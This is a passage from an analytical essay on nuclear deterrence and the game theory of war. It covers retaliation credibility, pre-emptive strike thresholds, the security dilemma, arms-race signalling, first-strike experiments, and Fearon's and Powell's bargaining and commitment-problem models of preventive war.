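Gauthier's later view supports treaties more than deterrence. A government that gains from a rival's compliance can have reason to comply in return, even if it could cheat unpunished, as long as it is still better off than it would be without the treaty.

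### Removing the choice

A nation that can't trust itself to retaliate might arrange for someone or something else to do it. Kavka describes two kinds of "retaliation-agent" that strategists had considered: people known to be strongly motivated to punish the offence, and machines programmed to respond automatically. A machine removes B's option of holding back. A now faces −100 if it attacks, so it waits, and B gets 3 instead of −100.

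A government that looks ahead can see that it will later back down from retaliating, and can prevent that by committing itself while it is still safe. This is probably the best answer for someone who relies only on self-preservation and long-term judgment. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour considered Gauthier's original calculation sensible only when a prior commitment makes retaliation certain.

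But if no one can stop a machine from retaliating after a real attack, no one can stop it after a false alarm either. If an accidental launch would be as disastrous as an enemy attack, the machine is worth building only if it reduces the chance of attack by more than it adds to the chance of accident. If both sides build one, a single false alarm could set off both machines. The machine also can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. The Soviet Union came closest to building one, with a system called Perimeter, but it didn't announce the system and left the final decision to a small crew in a bunker.

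Delegating the decision to officers keeps human judgment involved, but an officer in a surviving submarine may see no more point in revenge than the government would have. Each British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy who doesn't know what the prime minister wrote can't rule out retaliation, and with the payoffs above, a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

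### Leaving something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling looked for a nuclear threat that would be believable even if nobody expected a government to choose nuclear war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called it the "threat that leaves something to chance". The political scientists Pauly and McDermott retell his analogy of two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Neither climber can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, or dance on loose gravel, raising the chance that both fall by accident. In a crisis, a government can similarly raise the risk of unintended war by putting its forces on alert or sending its aircraft close to the enemy's.

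How much risk each side will accept depends on what it could gain. Suppose conceding a dispute is worth 0, war is worth −100, and a side that holds out will win unless war breaks out first. A government that values winning at 5 should hold out until the risk of war reaches 4.8 per cent. One that values it at 10 should hold out until the risk reaches 9.1 per cent, so it can outlast the other.

A strong wish to survive is a disadvantage in this contest. If the first government rated war at −1,000 instead of −100, it would give way once the risk of war reached 0.5 per cent. A rival that knew this could keep winning disputes by creating small risks. Schelling's method also conflicts with the definition of stable cooperation as something that survives crises and mistakes, because the threat works only if a mistake really could lead to war.

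The political scientist Robert Powell raised a deeper objection, which Pauly and McDermott quote. Even after an accident, a nuclear attack happens only if somebody decides to launch one. If launching one would be irrational, and leaders are rational and in control, the accident won't lead to nuclear war and "there is nothing to be left to chance".

### Anger and self-control

Pauly and McDermott answer Powell by dropping the assumption that leaders will decide rationally. They accept that leaders usually still have a choice, even after an accident, but argue that nobody can be sure what a frightened, humiliated or angry person will choose, and that this uncertainty makes the threat believable. They identify three sources of risk: accidents, a leader's loss of self-control, and a leader's loss of control over others. These can combine. For instance, a leader may think an unauthorised act by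 a single enemy unit was ordered from above, because people tend to see an adversary as more unified than it is.

The desire for revenge solves B's problem most directly, because someone who wants revenge gets something out of retaliating. Pauly and McDermott reject Schelling's claim that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly, since people who have been harmed often find it satisfying to hurt those responsible. Officials have used this desire in their threats. In 1991 US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons against American forces, "the American people would demand vengeance". Iraq didn't use them against those forces, but the warning may not have been the reason.

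Pauly and McDermott illustrate their theory with cases but do not test how often emotion changes a nuclear decision. The theory does explain how a threat can be believable even if carrying it out would be pointless. But the anger that makes the threat believable could also lead a government to escalate when there has been no attack, such as after a collision between two aircraft, even though its interest in survival would favour letting the matter drop.

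### Pretending to be mad

If real anger makes threats believable, a calm leader might try to fake it. Richard Nixon called this his "madman theory", according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted North Vietnam's leaders to think he was obsessed with communism and might do anything to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969 he sent eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons to circle near Soviet airspace.

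The plan failed. Pauly and McDermott cite a later interview with Nguyen Co Thach, a North Vietnamese official involved in the peace talks. He said his side understood that Nixon wanted to seem unpredictable, but also saw American troops leaving step by step, which made Nixon's "big stick" smaller. The North Vietnamese judged Nixon by what he could gain or lose, as they would judge any rational opponent. The operation also created dangers, including two B-52s flying unsafely close to each other.

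Pretending to be mad can fail even when the act is convincing. An opponent gives in to a threat because it expects to be spared if it does, and a leader who might attack anyway can't offer that assurance. The argument also assumes that each government knows the others are rational and want to survive, in which case nobody would believe the act.

### Does deterrence need irrational people?

The economist Alexander Field argued in 2014 that deterrence worked during the Cold War because people aren't entirely rational. He defined rational agents as "self-regarding", meaning they prefer more material goods to less and life to death. A self-regarding victim wouldn't retaliate, so a self-regarding attacker would strike at once. Since neither superpower struck, Field concluded that their leaders weren't rational in this sense.

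The political scientist Frank Zagare replied that Field had misunderstood the game. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, considers a game in which two nations first choose, simultaneously, whether to attack. If only one attacks, the other then decides whether to retaliate. The result depends on how each nation ranks the four outcomes, with 4 as the best:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma ranking | Chicken ranking |
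|---|---|---|
| Attack without retaliation | 4 | 4 |
| Peace | 3 | 3 |
| War on both sides | 2 | 1 |
| Suffer an attack without retaliating | 1 | 2 |

With the prisoner's dilemma ranking, the victim prefers to retaliate, since 2 is better than 1, so the threat is credible and rational nations can remain at peace. The threat is not credible with the Chicken ranking, because the victim prefers not to retaliate. Zagare allows only threats that a state would prefer to carry out. He criticises Schelling for assuming that each superpower was rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring the other. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, had made a similar assumption, writing in 1959 that "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us".

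Zagare shows that deterrence is consistent with rationality, if rationality means acting consistently on whatever preferences one has. He thinks Field's definition is too narrow. But the argument about self-preservation concerns nations that put their own survival first, and it can't simply be assumed that they would prefer to retaliate. Such a nation would prefer to retaliate only if doing so helped it survive, for example by destroying missiles that the attacker was about to launch. If retaliation would only add to the destruction, the nation would prefer not to retaliate, which is the ranking in Chicken. Field's definition is closer to what the argument assumes, even if it is a poor definition of rationality in general.

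Even the favourable ranking doesn't guarantee peace. In Zagare's game, both sides attacking immediately is also a subgame perfect equilibrium. Both would be better off with peace, but neither can bring it about by waiting while the other attacks. Zagare notes that deterrence can be consistent with rational choice without being robust or close to certain.

### What this does to the argument

In the two-move game, both governments want to survive, look ahead correctly and hold secure weapons, yet one still attacks. This counterexample refutes the claim that self-preservation and long-term judgment are enough by themselves. It holds only if the attacker gains from an unanswered strike, the victim remains free not to retaliate, and the attacker is almost certain that the victim won't. If the strike would ruin the attacker even without retaliation, peace doesn't depend on retaliation.

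Real governments are rarely that certain about each other, so the paradox is a poor reason to predict a nuclear attack. Lewis thought it had nothing to do with the deterrence the United States actually practised. A 2 per cent doubt was enough to deter A, though a promise to retaliate for an attack on an ally is easier to disbelieve. The doubt is still a difficulty for the argument, because it doesn't come from the victim's wish to survive once an attack has happened. It may come from anger, a machine, an officer's orders or the chance of an accident. Long-term judgment can lead a government to arrange some of these in advance, if it can find an arrangement that its rival will notice and that a false alarm won't trigger. Otherwise, governments that became calmer and more plainly devoted to survival would be less likely to start a war by accident, but their threats to retaliate would be harder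 to believe.

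## Can the wish to survive itself cause a first strike?

A government that cares only about its nation's survival may be too reluctant to fire after an attack, but too ready to fire before one. If its weapons wouldn't survive a surprise attack, waiting could be fatal. When a rival seems about to attack, the government may therefore launch a pre-emptive strike, even if it has no wish to harm that rival.

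*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) asked whether two rational players could end up in this position merely because of what each expects of the other. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, which illustrates the problem with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can see this, so he has a reason to shoot before the burglar does, which gives the burglar an even stronger reason to shoot first.

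### When waiting is more dangerous than attacking

Suppose that nation A wants only to survive. If it strikes first, B's remaining weapons destroy it with probability 0.2. If B strikes first, A's probability of destruction is 0.9. If neither attacks, A is safe. Let *p* be the probability that B attacks if A waits. A's risk of destruction is then 0.2 if it strikes and 0.9*p* if it waits, so it strikes when

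*p* > 0.2 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

A therefore attacks once it thinks B is more than about 22 per cent likely to attack, even if it still expects B to leave it alone. In the earlier formula, a strike was worthwhile only if victory was worth more than coexistence. Here A gets nothing from victory except safety, and it would gladly accept a guarantee that B would never attack.

The threshold depends on how much safer it is to go first:

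| Risk of destruction if A strikes first | Risk if B strikes first | A strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | never |

The last row shows the effect of secure retaliation. If A's risk is 0.9 whoever strikes first, striking first would help only if *p*, the probability of an attack by B, were greater than 1, which is impossible. This assumes that B's survivors would fire back. In the row above, A strikes only if it is nearly certain that B will attack, but a convincing false alarm could make it that certain.

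A stronger wish to survive doesn't raise the threshold, because it makes both risks matter more in the same proportion. Concern for B's people could raise it. If A counted killing them as being as bad as a further 0.3 probability of its own destruction, its threshold would rise from 22 to 56 per cent.

Looking further ahead can make A more likely to strike. Suppose the chance of an attack by B is 3 per cent a year. A government that considers only the coming year compares a risk of 0.027 from waiting with one of 0.2 from striking, and waits. A government that expects the danger to last ten years puts the total chance of an attack at about 26 per cent, and strikes now if it thinks a strike would end the danger for good. Schelling found something similar in a game where the players take turns to attack or wait, and each might attack irrationally on any turn. If the total danger over the remaining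 turns is high enough, whoever moves first attacks immediately.

### The security dilemma

Governments can also make each other less safe long before a crisis. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the term "security dilemma" to describe how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Germany's growing fleet in turn alarmed Britain, because it might have made an invasion possible.

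Jervis used the stag hunt, an assurance game, to explain why states that all want peace may still arm. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Similarly, states that value security above everything else tend to react to very small threats and to want more arms. Jervis thought France may have been an example in the 1920s, when it put security further ahead of its other goals than Britain did and kept a larger army. He also warned against the opposite mistake of conciliating an aggressor, as British leaders did when they saw Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances.

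According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. The other is whether weapons and policies for attack look different from those for defence. If they do, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor gives itself away. Together the two conditions produce four situations, for which Jervis suggested nuclear examples:

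| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Most dangerous: each side has vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's | Some danger, but both can be fairly safe: each side has well-protected land missiles |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay: each side relies on submarines that the other can find | Safest: each side relies on submarines that the other can't find |

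Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly, because neither side can defend its cities. Jervis argued that a secure ability to retaliate has the same effect as an advantage for defence. Missile submarines are especially reassuring because they are of little use for finding and sinking each other, so one side can build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

Leaders' beliefs about their weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves, and better foresight could sometimes make war more likely. Jervis argued that European leaders in 1914 thought attack had a great advantage, when trenches and machine guns had given it to defence. Had they known this, they would have hurried to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and war would have been less likely. In the 1950s, both superpowers relied on vulnerable forces. Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous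 if their leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### How a small doubt can spread

The burglar story suggests that mutual fear keeps growing until somebody shoots. When Schelling modeled it as a game between rational players, fear didn't escalate in the way he expected. He gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked. Each side also had some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident, and both sides knew these probabilities.

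If each side has a 0.2 probability of attacking irrationally or by accident, waiting is worth 0.64 when the other side also means to wait, and attacking is worth 0.4, so both wait. If the probability is 0.8 on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. War is no more likely than the original risk makes it if both probabilities are below 0.5, but it is certain if either is above 0.5. The danger doesn't build up gradually, because players who can see that the original risk doesn't justify an attack have no further reason to fear that the other side will attack out of fear.

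Schelling did get a gradual build-up when he added warning systems to his model. A system that is less likely to miss a real attack is also more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. If A becomes more worried about B, it sets its system to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack B by mistake. B then has reason to do the same. Each adjustment is sensible, but both nations end up in more danger. In one version of the model, with two equally dangerous sides, both would be better off with no warning systems. A weaker agreement, to make the systems less sensitive, would be hard to enforce because neither side could see how much evidence the other would require before launching.

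Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that fear can also spread between rational governments without any false alarms. They dropped Schelling's assumption that each side knows how dangerous the other is. In their model, two governments, each knowing its own preferences but not its rival's, decide simultaneously whether to buy new weapons. Nearly all possible governments would prefer that neither did, but would arm if they thought their rival probably would. A very small fraction would arm whatever the rival did.

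An example with invented numbers shows how the doubt spreads. Suppose that 2 per cent of possible governments would always arm, and another 3 per cent would arm if they saw a 2 per cent chance that their rival will. The second group knows about the first, so it arms too. The chance of facing an armed rival is now 5 per cent, which leads a further 5 per cent of governments to arm and raises the chance to 10 per cent. If each increase leads enough other governments to arm, the reasoning continues until even the calmest government arms. Governments can reason through all these steps before any of them has bought a weapon.

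The process stops, however, if no other government would arm at a 5 per cent risk, because the chance of facing an armed rival then stays at 5 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström found a condition under which an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare truly aggressive governments are. The condition requires a good deal of uncertainty about how much a rival stands to gain or lose by arming. Under this condition, knowing that the rival ranks peace first isn't enough to reassure a government.

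The same model could also describe a decision to attack. In the pre-emption calculation, a nation with a threshold of 6 per cent would attack before one with a threshold of 22 per cent, even if both wanted only to survive and reasoned correctly. The two nations may not know each other's thresholds.

### Laboratory strikes with nothing to gain

Experimenters have tested whether people strike first in games where doing so brings no direct reward. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could no longer strike. They used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and much less hostility where players trusted each other.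 *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80 per cent of players in this game struck out of fear.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race. They paired 228 Australian undergraduates for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all previous winnings, 90 per cent of later ones and the ability to strike. A strike ruined both players if they had the same number of rockets, and only the striker if he had fewer. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never buy a rocket or strike.

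| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 44.8% |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10.3% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70.0% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and they can trade | 26 | 26.9% |

In the trading version, the pair also bargained over AU$7 in each round, and a strike ended the bargaining.

When players could see each other's rockets, 12 pairs avoided strikes by staying even, but both players paid for a new rocket in every round. In the other 17 pairs one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs had a strike. In nine of them, a strike came as soon as one player led by a single rocket. Hiding the rockets discouraged strikes, because an attacker couldn't know who would be ruined, but players spent about the same on rockets in both versions. Of those who bought rockets in these two versions, 82 per cent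 gave insurance or security as their reason, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike.

But fear may not explain all the strikes. A player who was one rocket ahead was safe for the time being and could stay ahead by buying a rocket every round. That might cost AU$11 over the rest of the game, compared with AU$1.50 for a strike. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have struck to avoid this future spending. Such a strike is closer to preventive war, in which a nation attacks before its rival grows stronger, than to the burglar's problem.

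Simunovic tested that problem more directly in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, using a game that people played only once. Two strangers each had a red button on their screen for a limited time. If neither pressed it, both received the highest possible payoff. If one pressed it, that player paid a cost, and the other paid a higher cost and could no longer press. A significant share of people attacked, even though neither player had anything to gain. Simunovic also divided players into arbitrary groups, expecting them to spare members of their own group, but they attacked their own group as often as the other.

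These experiments can't show how often governments would strike. The students in the rocket game took home about AU$31.50 on average, and the most harm they could do was cost somebody an hour's earnings. A leader considering a nuclear strike would have to think about millions of deaths. Leaders also have advisers and may have studied their rival for years. Abbink and colleagues suggest that expert advice might bring governments close enough to shared rationality for peace without arms, but that even a small departure from it could lead rational players to behave very differently. The experiments do show that people sometimes attack somebody they otherwise have no reason to harm, because they fear what that person might do.

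### Can secure forces and talk remove the fear?

Schelling's answer was to protect the weapons, because he considered a balance stable only when each side could still retaliate after being attacked. This led him to an unusual position on disarmament. He considered weapons that can only kill civilians defensive, because they give their owner no reason to strike first, and thought the dangerous weapons were those that can destroy the other side's missiles and bombers.

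He also argued that a higher limit on missiles could be safer than a lower one. Suppose a nation needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the nation has 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. When both sides have equal forces, a successful first strike becomes harder as those forces grow, though a war would also be more destructive.

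Governments can also try to reassure each other. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, as Jervis recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that his government understood perfectly well that it couldn't launch a successful attack on the United States. If Kennedy believed him, he had no reason to pre-empt.

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which such messages are informative, even though every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and would therefore be expected to claim to be peaceful. An aggressive government sends a friendly message, because it will arm anyway and wants its rival not to. A very peaceful government also sends one. But a fairly tough government cares most about matching its rival, so it sends a hostile message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about what the rival will do. A friendly message therefore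 rules out the fairly tough governments, and if aggressive ones are rare enough, the chance of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero. Some risk remains because some friendly messages are lies. In 1935, for example, Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, with no intention of respecting it.

Talk doesn't help if the advantage of striking first is so large that a government would attack even a rival it expected to wait, and it can't correct a faulty warning system. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) presents a later bargaining model in which one side's aggression encourages the other's only if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the other side more cautious. Secure retaliation makes conflict extremely destructive, so it should weaken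 the spiral of fear, although a government may then be tempted to act aggressively because it expects its rival to back down, as in the game of Chicken.

Secure forces and honest talk would remove most of the incentive to pre-empt, but wanting to survive doesn't guarantee nations will have either. A frightened government may not want to depend on its rival's fear of retaliation, so it may look for ways to destroy the rival's weapons if war comes. Jervis gives the example of a state that learns to hunt missile submarines. It knows it would never use this ability for aggression, so it assumes its rival won't feel threatened.

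### Gavin's doubts about stability as a guide

Schelling's idea of stability influenced the 1972 treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles and missile defences, and analysts now apply it to new military technologies. The historian Francis Gavin thinks they should be more careful. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), he points out that Schelling himself gave conflicting advice, explaining how to reduce the fear of attack while also advising governments to exploit it. During the 1961 crisis over West Berlin, Schelling told Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose its targets to frighten Soviet leaders, not to win a battle. Paul Nitze, a senior American defence official, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might reply with six and the Americans with twelve, until one side decided to seek the advantages of a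 full first strike.

Gavin also thinks the early strategists misread history. By December 1941, American demands had made war with Japan very likely, and both governments knew it, yet the strategists treated Pearl Harbor as an attack out of nowhere. They also thought military timetables had dragged Europe into war in 1914, a war most historians now attribute to deliberate political decisions. The historians' view also weakens Jervis's account of 1914.

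The United States wanted to protect its allies as well as itself, which created another difficulty. It promised to defend Western Europe against the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its allies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. To make that promise believable, it looked for ways to destroy Soviet nuclear forces, which made the balance less stable. If the United States had accepted that neither side could escape retaliation, West Germany might have doubted the promise and built its own bomb, perhaps provoking a Soviet attack.

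Gavin concludes that political settlements matter more than the characteristics of weapons. In 1963, while the United States still had a large nuclear advantage, the superpowers reached an unwritten bargain in which the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would drop its demands on West Berlin. Their relations later got worse despite the 1972 treaties. Gavin claims only that stability failed to prevent this decline, not that it caused it.

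This evidence counts against using the fear of surprise attack to explain past wars, but it doesn't refute the pre-emption calculation. No government in 1914 or 1941 could hope to destroy its rival's means of retaliation within hours, so neither case shows what a government would do if it could. The calculation starts from A's belief that B might attack, and Gavin's emphasis on politics helps explain that belief. Settling a dispute such as Berlin makes an attack by B less likely, while secure forces raise how likely that attack must be before A would strike first.

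## Can patient, rational nations still fight or fail to agree?

Two governments in a dispute like the one over Berlin have a good reason to settle it, even if neither fears a surprise attack. A war would harm both, and they could avoid that harm by agreeing on the division the war would probably produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) used this point to test theories of war. A theory has to explain why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just show that a rational government might gain more from a war than it would lose.

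### Why a deal should exist

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than that, but any split that gives each side between $30 and $70 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B fractions c₁ and c₂ of what they dispute, both prefer peace when A's share is between *p* − c₁ and *p* + c₂.

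A more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If fighting cost each side $200, war would be worth −$150 to each, and even a side that got none of the $100 would be better off than if it had fought. Catastrophic technology therefore makes it very likely that such deals exist, but it doesn't help the two sides choose one, and a wider range gives them more to disagree about.

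Fearon assumed that the two sides could divide the disputed prize. A throne or a holy site may seem impossible to divide, but he thought governments could usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the sides have a better option than war even when the prize can't be divided. If two evenly matched sides tossed a coin for the $100, the toss would be worth $50 to each, compared with $30 for fighting after its costs. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem, a situation in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one can't rely on the other to keep it.

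### Secrets and bluffs

Governments may also miss the bargaining range because they know different things. If both sides in the $100 dispute were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so one of them must know something the other doesn't, such as how good its army is. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a motive to mislead. A government can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, and it can do better in a war by hiding its plans.

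In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army, which other powers had rarely seen fight. Fearon points out that Japanese leaders couldn't use this knowledge to get concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

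A government may also be unsure how much its rival is willing to give up. Suppose A decides how much of the $100 to seize, and war is again worth $30 to A. A doesn't know whether B is tough and will fight unless left at least $40, or weak and will accept as little as $10. A can take $60 without risking war. If A thinks B is weak with probability *w*, taking $90 is worth 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*), which is more than $60 when *w* is above one half. A may therefore rationally accept a risk of war of almost 50 per cent. B can't remove this risk by announcing it is tough, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

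A is more careful if it expects a catastrophe. If war were worth −$950 to A, it would take $90 only if it were more than 97 per cent sure that B was weak, so it might still accept a risk of war of nearly 3 per cent. This risk exists only if B believes that a war would stay limited or cares a great deal about the stakes. If B also expected destruction and valued the stakes at only $100, it would give them up.

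The weeks before the First World War show how hard it can be to make a true warning believable. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely ignored such warnings. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he hid how strongly it supported Austria's plans and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. A government can make a warning more convincing by mobilising its army, which a bluffer might be afraid to do, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

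Powell doubts that secrets explain long wars, since enemies learn a lot about each other in a few years of fighting. He also points out that Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s as it learned more about Hitler, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Fearon doubted part of his own explanation. A rational leader should suspect that an opponent who refuses to back down is stronger than expected, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader had reasoned this way. He suggested that disagreements about military strength may come more from ordinary limits on leaders' reasoning than from secrets. If so, some of these wars began with poor foresight and don't count against the claim that self-preservation and long-term judgment are enough.

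### Promises that a stronger nation won't keep

Commitment problems challenge that claim more directly, because they can cause war even when both governments know everything relevant. In one of Fearon's examples, from 1939, Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it couldn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

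A similar problem can lead a declining nation to start a preventive war against a rising one. In Fearon's account, the declining nation fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than the future attack that people usually cite to explain such wars. The rising nation would gladly promise to demand nothing more, since that might prevent an attack while it is weak. But both sides know that the rising nation will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

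German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could put more pressure on Germany's ally Austria in the Balkans, and no Russian promise of restraint would have been believable. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

Powell found a common pattern in preventive war, disputes over strategic territory like the Finnish islands, and attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first. In each case, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits and can't commit to future shares. Either can use force to secure some expected share of the stream, but fighting destroys part of it. Bargaining fails if the amount one side could secure by force is about to rise by more than fighting would destroy.

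For very patient nations, Powell's condition for preventive war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising nation's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys permanently. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the rising nation's chance has to increase by more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys a fifth, it has to increase by more than 25 points. If war destroys half, the increase would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible.

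This result supports the argument about catastrophic technology. If war would destroy half or more of what two nations are disputing, neither has a reason for preventive war, however fast its rival is growing. But the formula assumes that a war now would be as destructive as a war later. If a nation already has nuclear weapons and its rival is still developing them, attacking now may cause only a small fraction of the destruction that a later war would. Russell reasoned this way when he proposed threatening the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and a nation that feared a rival's progress in AI might reason the same way.

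### When patience makes war more attractive

Fearon's model of preventive war shows how caring about the future can lead to an attack. Suppose nation A is rising, nation B is declining, and they divide a benefit worth 1 every year. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on. The winner keeps the whole benefit forever, and fighting causes each side a one-time loss of *c*.

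If B fights now, it can expect

(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − δ) − *c*.

If B waits, the most that A can do for it is to give it the whole benefit this year. From next year, A will offer just enough to stop B from fighting, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *c*(1 − δ) a year. B therefore fights if

(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − δ) − *c* > 1 + δ[1 − *p*₂ − *c*(1 − δ)] ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and simplifying gives

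δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

In words, B attacks if the discount factor times A's later chance of winning, minus A's present chance, is greater than the cost of war times the square of (1 minus the discount factor). Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this condition in an experiment where A's chance rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and war cost each side 0.2. With those values:

| Discount factor | δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ | *c*(1 − δ)² | B's total if it fights | B's best total if it waits | Prediction |
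|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.098 | 0.80 | 1.07 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.018 | 2.13 | 1.56 | War |

Here a discount factor above 0.5 leads to war, whereas nations in the repeated prisoner's dilemma needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep cooperating. B's military advantage lasts only a year, but its later weakness is permanent, so the more B cares about later years, the more it loses by waiting.

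Both sides would still prefer a lasting deal to war. At a discount factor of 0.7, if A gave B 70% of the benefit every year, B would get 2.33 in total and A would get 1.00, compared with 2.13 and 0.80 from war. But after the first year A could cut B's share to 24%, and B would do no better by fighting.

Patience also makes B willing to pay more for a war. With the same chances of winning, the costliest war that B would start is:

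| Discount factor | Highest cost, in years of the whole benefit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 69 |

B suffers the losses only once but keeps the gains for ever, so a patient nation might accept a terrible war from which it expected to recover. This reasoning doesn't apply to permanent damage, which a nuclear war could do. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction of the benefits. If that fraction is above about 29 per cent, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in A's chance of winning isn't enough to make B attack at any discount factor.

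### Two experiments on preventive war

Tingley recruited 72 students and assigned 36 to each of two discount factors, 0.7 and 0.3, which were the chance that a pair would play another round. In each round, player A offered player B a share of one dollar. If B rejected the offer, both paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent afterwards. Each student played against 11 others, then repeated the whole set of games.

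According to the theory, B should reject every first offer when the chance of another round is 0.7. When it is 0.3, A should offer about 73 cents and B should accept. The students rejected these percentages of first offers:

| | Chance of another round: 0.7 | Chance of another round: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of games, all offers | 54% | 55% |
| First set of games, offers of 70 cents or more | 43% | 24% |
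| Second set of games, all offers | 63% | 51% |
| Second set of games, offers of 70 cents or more | 61% | 35% |

In the first set of games, overall rejection rates were almost the same, although students rejected offers of at least 70 cents far more often when the game was more likely to continue. In the second set, overall rejection rates differed by 12 percentage points in the predicted direction. This is fairly weak evidence, because a result at least this favourable to the theory would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the discount factor made no difference (p = .08, one-tailed). The difference was larger and statistically clearer for generous offers.

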